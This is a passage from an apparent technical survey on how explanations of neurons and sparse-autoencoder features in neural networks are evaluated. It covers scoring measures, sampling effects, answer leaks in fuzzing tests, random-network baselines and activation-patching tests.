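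Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with an invented neuron that fires only on pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron is active on the first three. The F1 and correlation columns are calculated from the formulas above.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
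| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | undefined |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", and precision is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU, F1 or correlation. Every image shows an animal, so the correlation for "animal" is undefined and the explanation can't be used to predict which images activate the neuron.

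Ratings of top images measure recall, which doesn't depend on what the other images show.

### Removing and adding concept labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests for any measure. Both start from a unit and its correct concept. The missing-labels test changes each 1 in $c$ to 0 with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has about doubled, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. Either change should lower the score.

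The researchers rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in both tests. They used real units from image classifiers and GPT-2 models in eight settings, and simulated units whose activations match a concept perfectly. The table gives the average results for the real units.

| Measure | What it compares | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Verdict |
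|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Activations and concept labels, relative to their averages | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | The same, without subtracting the averages | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| AUPRC | Precision and recall over all thresholds on $c$ | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | Precision and recall at one threshold | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | Overlap of active inputs and concept inputs | 94% | 100% | Pass |
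| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with $a$ and $c$ swapped | 99% | 96% | Borderline |
| WPMI | How much likelier the concept is on active inputs | 96% | 59% | Borderline |
| Recall | Share of active inputs that have the concept | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on active and inactive inputs, averaged | 99% | 54% | Fail |
| AUC | How often an active input has a higher $c$ than an inactive one | 95% | 59% | Fail |
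| Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation on a sample rich in strong activations | 88% | 60% | Fail |
| Precision | Share of concept inputs that are active | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with $a$ and $c$ swapped | 64% | 100% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | AUC with $a$ and $c$ swapped | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation with the concept minus without it | 60% | 99% | Fail |
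| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which $a$ and $c$ agree | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation of ranks | 64% | 49% | Fail |
| Spearman, top-and-random | The same, on a sample rich in strong activations | 80% | 60% | Fail |

A figure near 50% often means that the score changed at random. For example, randomly deleting half the concept labels removes active and inactive inputs in equal proportion, so precision is as likely to rise as to fall. Recall's figure is 0% because recall cannot fall when labels are added. Inverse AUPRC is borderline because it failed on simulated units that were active on about half of all inputs. WPMI passed or failed depending on its settings.

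F1 and IoU had one weak result that is not visible in the averages. On the output units of a network that classifies photographs of places, their scores fell in only 57% of cases when labels were missing. Correlation scored at least 97% in every setting. Nobody knows the correct concept for a hidden unit, so the researchers used the one with the highest IoU. That choice favored F1 and IoU, but correlation still scored 100% on those units.

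The errors in real explanations are rarely random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier, using narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The same five measures passed. Many of the usual problems with neuron labels are that they are too narrow or too broad. An explanation that names only one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts is too narrow, and "bird" is too broad for a neuron that fires only on flying birds.

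### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failing measures work well when a concept is common. They become unreliable when nearly all inputs lack the concept and leave the unit inactive, because agreement on those inputs can outweigh the results on the rest.

Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and its explanation fits exactly those 10. Every measure in the table below is then 1. Now suppose we double the number of inputs labeled with the concept, so that the explanation also covers 10 inputs on which the unit is inactive.

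| Measure | Calculation after doubling | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9,990 / 10,000 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | (1 + 9,980 / 9,990) / 2 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 2 × 10 / (10 + 20) | 0.67 |
| IoU | 10 / 20 | 0.50 |

Half of the inputs that fit the explanation now fail to activate the unit, yet accuracy has hardly changed. In general, if the concept occurs in a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, doubling its labels lowers accuracy by $\gamma$, but it lowers F1 by one third however rare the concept is. The exact cut-off of 0.001 matters little, because the drop in accuracy shrinks towards zero as the concept gets rarer, so accuracy would fail at any cut-off once the concept was rare enough.

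Such rarity is normal. Each ImageNet category, for example, covers 0.1% of the images. More measures passed on a dataset of bird photographs, where every concept appeared in at least 5% of images. SAE features are a particular concern because they are so rarely active.

### Why top-and-random sampling misleads

Correlation passes both tests on a full dataset, but OpenAI calculated it with top-and-random sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this by drawing 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. Correlation failed the extra-labels test on this sample.

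The reason, as with the neuron labelled "2000 and 2001", is that only the random half of the sample can reveal the false labels. If false labels cover a fraction $\gamma$ of the data, the chance that 25 random inputs include at least one is 93% for $\gamma = 0.1$, 22% for 0.01 and 2.5% for 0.001. In the simulations, the score fell in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of trials, close to these values. The sample behaves much like a test of recall, which helps explain why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores among OpenAI's best-scoring labels. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used the rank-based version of this score, which also fails.

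Oversampling strong activations biases the score only if the researcher treats the sample as representative. Weighting each input in inverse proportion to how much the sampling over-represents it removes the bias.

Tests that generate new inputs from the explanation have the opposite problem, which is that many concept labels are missing. They usually set $c$ to 1 for the generated inputs and 0 for an ordinary dataset, even though some of the ordinary inputs also contain the concept. Measures such as the mean activation difference barely respond to missing labels, so this affects them little, but they also favour explanations that are too narrow. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring precision on generated sentences and recall on existing text. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried other pairs of measures, and found that the average of one that passes the missing-labels test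 and one that passes the extra-labels test usually passes both.

### Ranking the correct explanation first

A measure could pass both label tests and still be poor at identifying the right explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore compared the measures on units with a known concept, mainly the output units of classifiers, where the unit for "goldfish" should track goldfish. They used each measure to score every pairing of a unit with a candidate explanation, then checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. They summarized each measure's performance as an AUPRC, which is 1 if every correct pairing outscores every incorrect one and close to 0 for random guessing.

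Over ten set-ups, correlation had the highest average score (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Precision averaged 0.80, despite failing the missing-labels test. Recall averaged 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66.

The measures differed more when broader explanations were available. With only the 1,000 ImageNet categories as candidates, which are narrow and mutually exclusive, nearly all the measures scored above 0.99, and correlation, top-and-random correlation and recall looked equally good. After the researchers added about 400 broader categories and matching units, correlation fell to 0.94, top-and-random correlation to 0.44 and recall to 0.08.

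Output units match one concept unusually closely because training pushes them towards it, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may differ. They also describe their label tests as necessary but not sufficient, so a measure can pass them and still be bad.

Cosine similarity passed both tests and came second in the ranking, but it depends on a unit's average activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in a model trained to recognise attributes of birds, cosine similarity's score for ranking explanations dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while the scores of all other measures stayed the same. The next layer can cancel such a constant by adjusting its own offset, so adding it doesn't change what the unit represents. Correlation is the safer choice because it subtracts the averages before computing cosine similarity.

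### How much data a score needs

Even a good measure can mislead if it comes from too few inputs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a score on a sample can be from its true value, meaning the value on the whole population of inputs. They assume that the $n$ inputs in the sample are independent random draws and that the explanation comes from a fixed list of $M$ candidates. For accuracy, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for every candidate is at most

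$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The candidate with the highest sample score then has a true score within $2r$ of the best on the list. With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is 0.023, so that candidate's true score is within 0.046 of the best.

For precision, $n$ in the formula becomes the number of inputs that contain the concept. With only 10 such inputs, $r$ is 0.73, so the estimate gives almost no information about a score between 0 and 1. Reducing $r$ to 0.05 would take about 2,100 inputs with the concept, or 2.1 million inputs in all if the concept occurs in one in a thousand.

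Accuracy had the smallest sampling error in simulations by Yan and colleagues, but this doesn't make it a good choice for rare concepts, because it barely depends on whether the explanation is right. In the example with 10 true cases, doubling the concept labels changed accuracy by 0.001, far less than the margin of 0.023.

The guarantee is also narrower than the word "faithful" in the paper's title suggests. It ensures only that the chosen explanation is close to the best on the list, according to one measure and for one source of data, so all the candidates may still be poor. The guarantee also doesn't carry over from one text collection to another, which was the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

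A labelling method might also choose a different explanation if it were given slightly different data. To test this, Yan and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original images with replacement, so some images appeared several times and others not at all. They labelled each neuron on every dataset and counted how often each concept was chosen.

They tried this with two older methods for image models. Network Dissection compares activations with hand-marked regions of images, and CLIP-Dissect matches them to concepts using CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The most common concept won the following share of runs on average:

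| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |

Neither method is consistently more stable, and for many neurons the label from a single run could change if the same images were resampled. Yan and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a set of concepts, starting with the most frequent and adding more until the set covers, say, 95 of the 100 runs. Any concept outside this set was chosen in at most five runs, which is unlikely to happen to the correct concept if it is usually chosen.

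The proof that turns this reasoning into a guarantee assumes that the correct concept is on the list and beats every other concept by a clear margin. It also treats the runs as independent trials, although they all reuse the same images. An unrepresentative set of images could mislead all 100 runs in the same way, so a stable explanation can still be wrong.

### Human ratings across the whole range

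Measuring correlation properly with human raters is expensive because someone has to judge every input, including the many that leave the neuron inactive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that it would cost about $600 to evaluate one explanation on 50,000 images. Their raters, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were also wrong about 23% of the time. At that error rate, if a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a rater would mark about 38 of them correctly and about 11,500 others by mistake.

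A random sample of a few hundred images would probably contain none of the 50. The researchers therefore use SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess where the concept is present. They mostly sample images that, by this guess, contribute a lot to the correlation, and draw the rest of the sample uniformly. If $p(x)$ is an image's probability under uniform sampling and $q(x)$ its probability under this method, they multiply its contribution by $p(x)/q(x)$. An image that the method makes 50 times as likely to be drawn counts for one fiftieth as much. Top-and-random sampling lacks this correction. The method needs about one thirteenth as many images as uniform sampling.

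One way to handle rating errors is to calculate the probability that the concept is present in an image, given all the ratings. Suppose the concept is present in 5% of images and each rater is wrong 23% of the time. If all three raters say yes, the probability is 0.66, but if only two do, it is 0.15. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases.

With both techniques, a study of 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. The study tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image. Linear Explanations, the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations, performed best. Two newer methods that use language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focus on the highest activations and produce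 explanations that are too specific.

Linear Explanations may have had an advantage because it chose its labels using SigLIP, which also informed the estimates of whether each concept was present. It still ranked first when those estimates excluded SigLIP, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was then not statistically significant.

The best average correlation was only about 0.2, which corresponds to 4% of the variation in activations. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a concept that is either present or absent cannot predict how strongly a neuron fires on different examples of it. But some neurons had much higher correlations, including one for mountain goats at above 0.5, so the low average also reflects neurons that no single concept describes well. The study did not cover SAE features. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025), an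 earlier version of the work, suggests that language-model explainers might do better on those, because an SAE feature's strongest activations show more fully what it responds to.

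## Checking that a score depends on the explanation and on what the model learned

Even an accurate score, based on a good measure and plenty of data, may not depend on the label or on what the network learned. The test items may contain clues that let a judge answer correctly without the label. Or the label may correctly describe a pattern that the unit would show even in an untrained network. Researchers can check for both problems by replacing one part of the test and scoring again.

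Researchers can check whether clues in the test items let a judge score well without the right explanation. They usually shuffle the explanations, so that the judge receives one written for a different unit. The score should then fall to chance. Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. In a detection test on 50 features, Jev's balanced accuracy was 0.80 with the real explanations and 0.50 with shuffled ones. Another check is to remove the explanation and measure how well a simple rule does on the same items.

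To check whether a score reflects training, researchers repeat the whole procedure, from writing labels to scoring them, on a network with random weights. If scores stay high on that network, a high score is weak evidence that a label describes something the model has learned.

### Fuzzing items that give away the answer

In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. Chen examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with their labels and scores. The main sample had 1,001 runs by language-model judges on 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 passages in which the feature is active and five in which it isn't.

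The answer leaks because the software marks active and inactive passages by different rules. In an active passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. An inactive passage has no activations, so the software marks random tokens. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens per active passage, rounded up. That average includes tokens below the 30% threshold, which aren't marked in active passages, so inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9.

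Suppose a "years" feature fires strongly on the year and weakly on two neighbouring tokens in every active passage. Each active passage then gets one mark and each inactive passage gets three. Anyone can get every item right without reading the label or the text by answering "yes" when a passage has one mark and "no" when it has three.

On the stored runs, this counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language-model judges. However, the rule uses the number of marks in the inactive passages, which the judges don't know. Chen therefore tried a version without this information, which answers "yes" to any passage with fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. It scored 0.905. Because Chen devised this version after seeing the data, Chen then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the judges. On a small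 set of 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the original rule again clearly beat the judges (0.981 against 0.794), but the second version's lead was too uncertain to count as evidence.

The position of the marks also helps to show whether a passage is active. Neuronpedia's passages for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token of an active passage nearly always has a mark. The software picks the "random" marks with the same seed every time, and they almost never fall on the ninth token. A rule that checks only this token scored 0.979. In items that Chen built following EleutherAI's current code, every inactive passage has a mark at one fixed position, and a rule that checks that position scored 0.978.

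Neuronpedia stores the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software. The reconstruction is probably right, because the same code reproduced the order of the items in all 2,030 stored runs that Chen checked.

The judges didn't necessarily exploit the leak in the items. Neither of the two main judges was less likely to accept an active passage when it had the same number of marks as the inactive ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token had no mark, but for Llama 3.1 70B the difference was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.838 may therefore come mostly from the judges using the label, but the score alone can't establish this because a rule that ignores the label scores higher.

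### Credit for knowing which passages are active

OpenAI's simulation test has a different weakness. Its score pools the tokens of all passages, so a simulator earns credit both for telling active passages from inactive ones and for finding the right tokens within a passage. Chen separates the two. If $B$ is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions, then

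$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{B\hat B}\;r_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within passages, calculated after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens' values, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the passages' true and predicted averages, weighted by passage length. If a simulator predicts the same value for every token in a passage, $\hat B$ is 1 and the first term disappears. Its score is then at most $\sqrt{B}$, which it reaches by predicting each passage's true average.

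This ceiling depends on how spread out the activity is. For example, a neuron might activate on five of ten 64-token passages. The ceiling is 0.09 if it fires equally strongly on one token in each of those five, but 0.58 if it fires on half of their tokens. In the second case, someone who knows nothing about individual tokens can still get a respectable score.

Chen calculated the following average scores for 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL, using OpenAI's passages and GPT-4's labels.

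| Source of the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Each passage's true average activation | 0.288 |
| 1 for the five top passages, 0 for the rest | 0.227 |
| Jev, with the real label | 0.197 |
| GPT-4's simulator, with the real label | 0.160 |
| Jev, with a shuffled label | 0.017 |

The first two rows use information that the simulators did not have, so they are there for comparison and are not evidence of cheating. The second row relies on OpenAI's files listing the five top passages first, an order GPT-4 never saw. The two rows show that a pooled score of 0.160 could come entirely from recognising the right kind of passage. $r_{\text{within}}$ shows whether it did. It averaged 0.143 for GPT-4 and 0.165 for Jev, so both simulators had limited success at locating the right tokens.

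### Repairing the tests

The fuzzing leak disappears if each inactive passage receives the marks of an active passage of the same length. The marks then carry no information about the answer, so any rule that uses only the marks should score about 0.5. After this change, the ninth-token rule fell from 0.979 to 0.494 and the counting rule from 0.969 to 0.499. Chen also ran Llama 3.1 70B on the old and new items, and its score of 0.861 changed by only 0.001, so at least for this judge, the score did not come from the marks.

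Cutting passages at random points removes position clues. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all others gives a simulation score of 0.732 on Neuronpedia's centred passages. Chen took 49 of the features and cut new 64-token windows from web text, with the strongest activation at a random place in each active window. Predicting the centre token then scored 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and most of the 0.331 came from within passages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

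Chen proposes a general standard based on such comparisons. Let $S$ be the best score that any rule from a list fixed in advance achieves on the same items without reading the label or the text. A judge's score counts as evidence about a label $e$ only if

$$\text{score}(e) > S \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(\tilde e) \le S,$$

where $\tilde e$ is a shuffled label. Jev met this standard on the new windows, where the fixed-position rules scored close to zero. The true passage averages were a tougher yardstick, at 0.166. Jev's lead over them was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests in the study.

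Another of Chen's experiments shows that shuffling alone would not be enough. Chen trained a small network to predict, from a label and one of Neuronpedia's passages, which tokens activate the feature. With a blank label, the network kept only 12% of its score, which suggests that it relied heavily on the label. But when Chen trained the same network without any labels, it reached 83% of the full score. The first network had never seen a blank label in training, so its failure was weak evidence of how much of the task was possible without one.

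### Whether the leaks change rankings

Most researchers use these scores to compare features or SAEs, and a leak that raises every score equally would not change their ranking. Chen found no evidence that published rankings are wrong. Jev's scores for the 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new windows, and 0.51 with the scores of the ninth-token rule. Chen had decided in advance to report harm to the rankings only if the second correlation was clearly larger than the first.

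That test may have been too weak to find a problem. When Chen added a position clue to some or all of the features, the test detected no harm in any of the 200 trials at each setting. The added clue raised the scores but hardly changed the order, so it is still unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering.

Jev's average dropped from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on the new windows. A separate experiment traced this to length rather than position. Scores were 0.084 higher on 17-token windows than on 64-token windows, while centring the window made almost no difference. Scores from two valid tests may therefore not be comparable if the tests use text of different lengths.

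### Networks that have learned nothing

The idea of testing an explanation method on a random network comes from research on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. With some popular methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, the maps barely changed, so they could not explain what the classifier had learned. They had looked convincing because they traced the object's outline, much as a simple edge detector would.

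Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings (the vector for each token) |
|---|---|---|
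| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, same mean and variance as the trained weights | Trained |
| Fully randomised | Random, same mean and variance as the trained weights | Random but fixed for each token |
| Before training | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and then judged them by fuzzing and detection. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. This suggests that the scores depend more on each word having a consistent vector than on training. The fully randomised network has consistent vectors despite being untrained, whereas the noise control has all the trained weights but no consistent vector for any word.

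A random network can produce such features because it doesn't destroy the structure of its input. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where most entries of $z$ are zero and $\varepsilon$ is small noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$, a combination of new directions with the same sparse $z$, so an SAE can still pick out individual words. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random layers with a non-linear function may make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

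The features themselves did differ between the trained and random networks. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of its activation that fell on each token $t$ in its top passages, then the entropy of those shares, $-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$. The entropy is zero if a feature fires on a single token and increases as its activation spreads over more tokens. It rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random networks. One feature in an untrained network fired on "papers" in any sense of the word. Another, in a fully randomised network, fired on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", although its label was about people or entities with authority.

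A label like "the word 'papers'" can deserve a high score, because it really does predict when the feature fires. But a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. A feature that fires only on "1959" could exist in a network with random weights. One that fires on "1959", "1066" and "the year before 2002" is much better evidence of learning, because a fully randomised network gives these strings unrelated vectors. Some features in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both high entropy and a high score, a combination not found in the random networks.

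Equal averages also don't mean that SAEs find nothing in trained models, as Heap and colleagues say explicitly. In the smallest Pythia models, however, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers, and in models that play chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Whether random networks match trained ones seems to depend on the model and the data, so researchers have to run this control for each new case.

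### Random parts inside the sparse autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this tests a different source of apparent interpretability. If a partly random SAE scores as well as a normal one, the score doesn't show that the SAE has learned the right features, even if the language model has learned them.

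They tried three versions of the baseline. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. With a soft-frozen decoder, training can adjust each direction, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8. A frozen encoder keeps the random pattern that each feature responds to, so training can adjust only the feature's threshold and the decoder. In the paper's headline figures, these baselines score close to normal SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for label accuracy in a detection test, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

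For probing, the researchers predict a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from the single most useful feature. For causal editing, they copy selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model places Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The full results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B are less uniform than the headline result.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
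|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the headline editing figure from the soft-frozen decoder, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on both. In all 30 comparisons, which covered two types of SAE and three layers in two language models, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance. It was significantly better for probing in 21 comparisons and for editing in 20.

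The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which training can turn in any direction perpendicular to the start. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which cuts that component to about 0.31, and the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This result supports their case better than the one from the original setting.

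The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for testing whether labels are true, because the encoder alone decides when a feature fires. The two decoder baselines have fully trained encoders, so their labels unsurprisingly do well. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had a label accuracy above 0.7, while the average label accuracy for the trained SAE was 0.90. Label accuracy therefore separated learned patterns of activity from random ones, but it gave little information about the decoder's directions.

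One objection is that SAEs may represent concepts through groups of features, so tests of single features miss what training adds. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer features one at a time. They also repeated the probing test with five features per concept, and the best baseline was still only 3% to 8% behind. They describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

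### Scores that change from run to run

A score can also depend on arbitrary choices in the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same SAE features repeatedly while changing one choice at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

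where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. A value of 1 means that every run gives a feature the same score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The table shows the results for the model Pythia-160M. Purity measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on passages that express the concept in its label.

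| What changes between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Which 10 of the 100 top passages the explainer sees | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label, same meaning | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording a label made little difference except in fuzzing, but choosing different example passages changed the scores almost completely. The random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. If a paper reports a better score for a new SAE from a single run, the improvement may therefore be due to a lucky choice of passages.

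The mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections, which hides the fact that the highest-scoring features changed. For simulation, detection and purity, the top-ten lists from different draws overlapped about as little as two random lists of ten from the 250 features, which would share 0.4 features on average. This matters most to researchers who pick a few high-scoring features to study or steer.

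Some of this variation is real. A feature's correct score may differ between Wikipedia and computer code, as the sentences that activated BERT's neurons suggested. But scores also disagreed between two general collections of web text, where a real difference is less likely. The ICC can be low simply because the features are about equally good. The tests were also small. Detection used at most ten active and ten inactive passages per feature, and an accuracy of 0.75 on 20 items has a standard error of about 0.10, so longer tests would probably give more stable scores.

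Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features barely overlap. They note that passing this check doesn't make a score valid. Chen observes that a clue present in every run adds no variation, so a test that leaks its answers could look stable.

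## Testing neurons by replacing or removing their activity

To test whether a neuron affects the output as its label suggests, researchers change its activation while the model runs. They either replace the activation with its value from another input or remove the neuron's contribution.

### Swapping a value between prompts

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, runs a model on one input while part of its internal state has the value from another input. In Huang and colleagues' example of a "years" neuron, the steps are:

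1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation at the token "2000".
2. Start a run on the base prompt, "The year after 2023 is".
3. At the token "2023", overwrite the neuron's activation with the recorded value. Compute everything else as usual, so that later layers respond to the new value.
4. Compare the answer with the one that the label predicts, which here is 2001 instead of the usual 2024.

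In symbols, let $M(s)$ be the run on the source prompt $s$, $a_t$ the neuron's activation at token $t$, and $z$ the recorded value. $M_{a_t \leftarrow z}(b)$ is the run on the base prompt $b$ with that value in place, and $\tau$ picks out the answer from a run. The label predicts that

$$\tau\big(M_{a_t \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big).$$

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs for which this holds.

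The test is a form of causal mediation analysis. A mediator is something through which a cause produces its effect. For example, if a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is the mediator. Here the cause is the year in the prompt, the effect is the answer, and the neuron is the proposed mediator. The swap changes the neuron's activity but not the prompt, so any change in the answer must come through the neuron. IIA counts a swap as successful only if the answer becomes the source prompt's answer.

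A neuron with no effect can still have an IIA above zero, because replacing its activity counts as a success when both prompts have the same answer. On a task with two equally common answers, such as "he" and "she", this would happen in about half of randomly chosen pairs. Researchers therefore need to compare the neuron's IIA with that of random neurons.

### GPT-4's labels under intervention

Huang and colleagues applied this test to OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. They chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 labels, or 27% of the total, and wrote two tasks for each concept. One example per concept is below.

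| Concept | Share of all labels | Example task | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert 2 miles to kilometres | 3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | Put "play" into the past tense | played |
| Locations | 4% | Name the capital of Canada | Ottawa |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose a pronoun for Alice | she |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Name the day after Wednesday | Thursday |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Choose a pronoun for "the cats" | they |

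GPT-2 XL had to answer at least 30 versions of each prompt correctly. The researchers paired these versions at random to make 256 base–source pairs. In layers 1 to 24, they swapped activations at the word that expressed the concept, and in later layers they swapped them at the last token.

They also swapped many neurons at once. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to the concept, then measured IIA after swapping the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%. For comparison, they repeated this with neurons in random order and with neurons ranked by how well their activations tracked the concept.

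On most tasks, editing the neurons picked out by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as editing random ones. The labels did better than random selection only for numbers, and even there they did far worse than the ranking by activation.

The experiment's design may explain part of this gap. The ranking by activation used the neurons' activity on the test prompts, which GPT-4 had never seen. Labels about plurals and time expressions are also so rare that even the top 1% of a layer would usually include many neurons with other labels. But rarity doesn't explain the poor results for verbs and locations, which have thousands of labels each.

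The tasks were sensitive enough to show an effect, because swapping all the neurons in the first MLP layer changed the answers on every task. The 20% of these neurons that best tracked the concept, still more than 1,000 neurons, accounted for 80% of this effect. In middle and later layers, the researchers had to swap several consecutive layers together to see an effect, and they found no task on which swapping a single neuron was enough.

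A failed swap can mean the label is wrong. Huang and colleagues found that a neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" was about as active on words like "enormous" as on words like "tiny", so copying its value from a sentence about a tiny dinosaur to one about an enormous dinosaur would change very little.

A failure can also mean that the neuron is too small a unit. If the model represents a year as a pattern across hundreds of neurons, changing one of them barely alters the pattern, even if that neuron's label is accurate.

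A task may also fail because it does not involve the neuron's role. A neuron labelled "numbers" in the first layer might help recognise a number, while one with the same label in a middle layer might help compare two numbers. Only the second would matter in a comparison that takes place in the middle layers. Huang and colleagues therefore count one successful task as strong evidence for a label, and each failed task as a further reason to doubt it.

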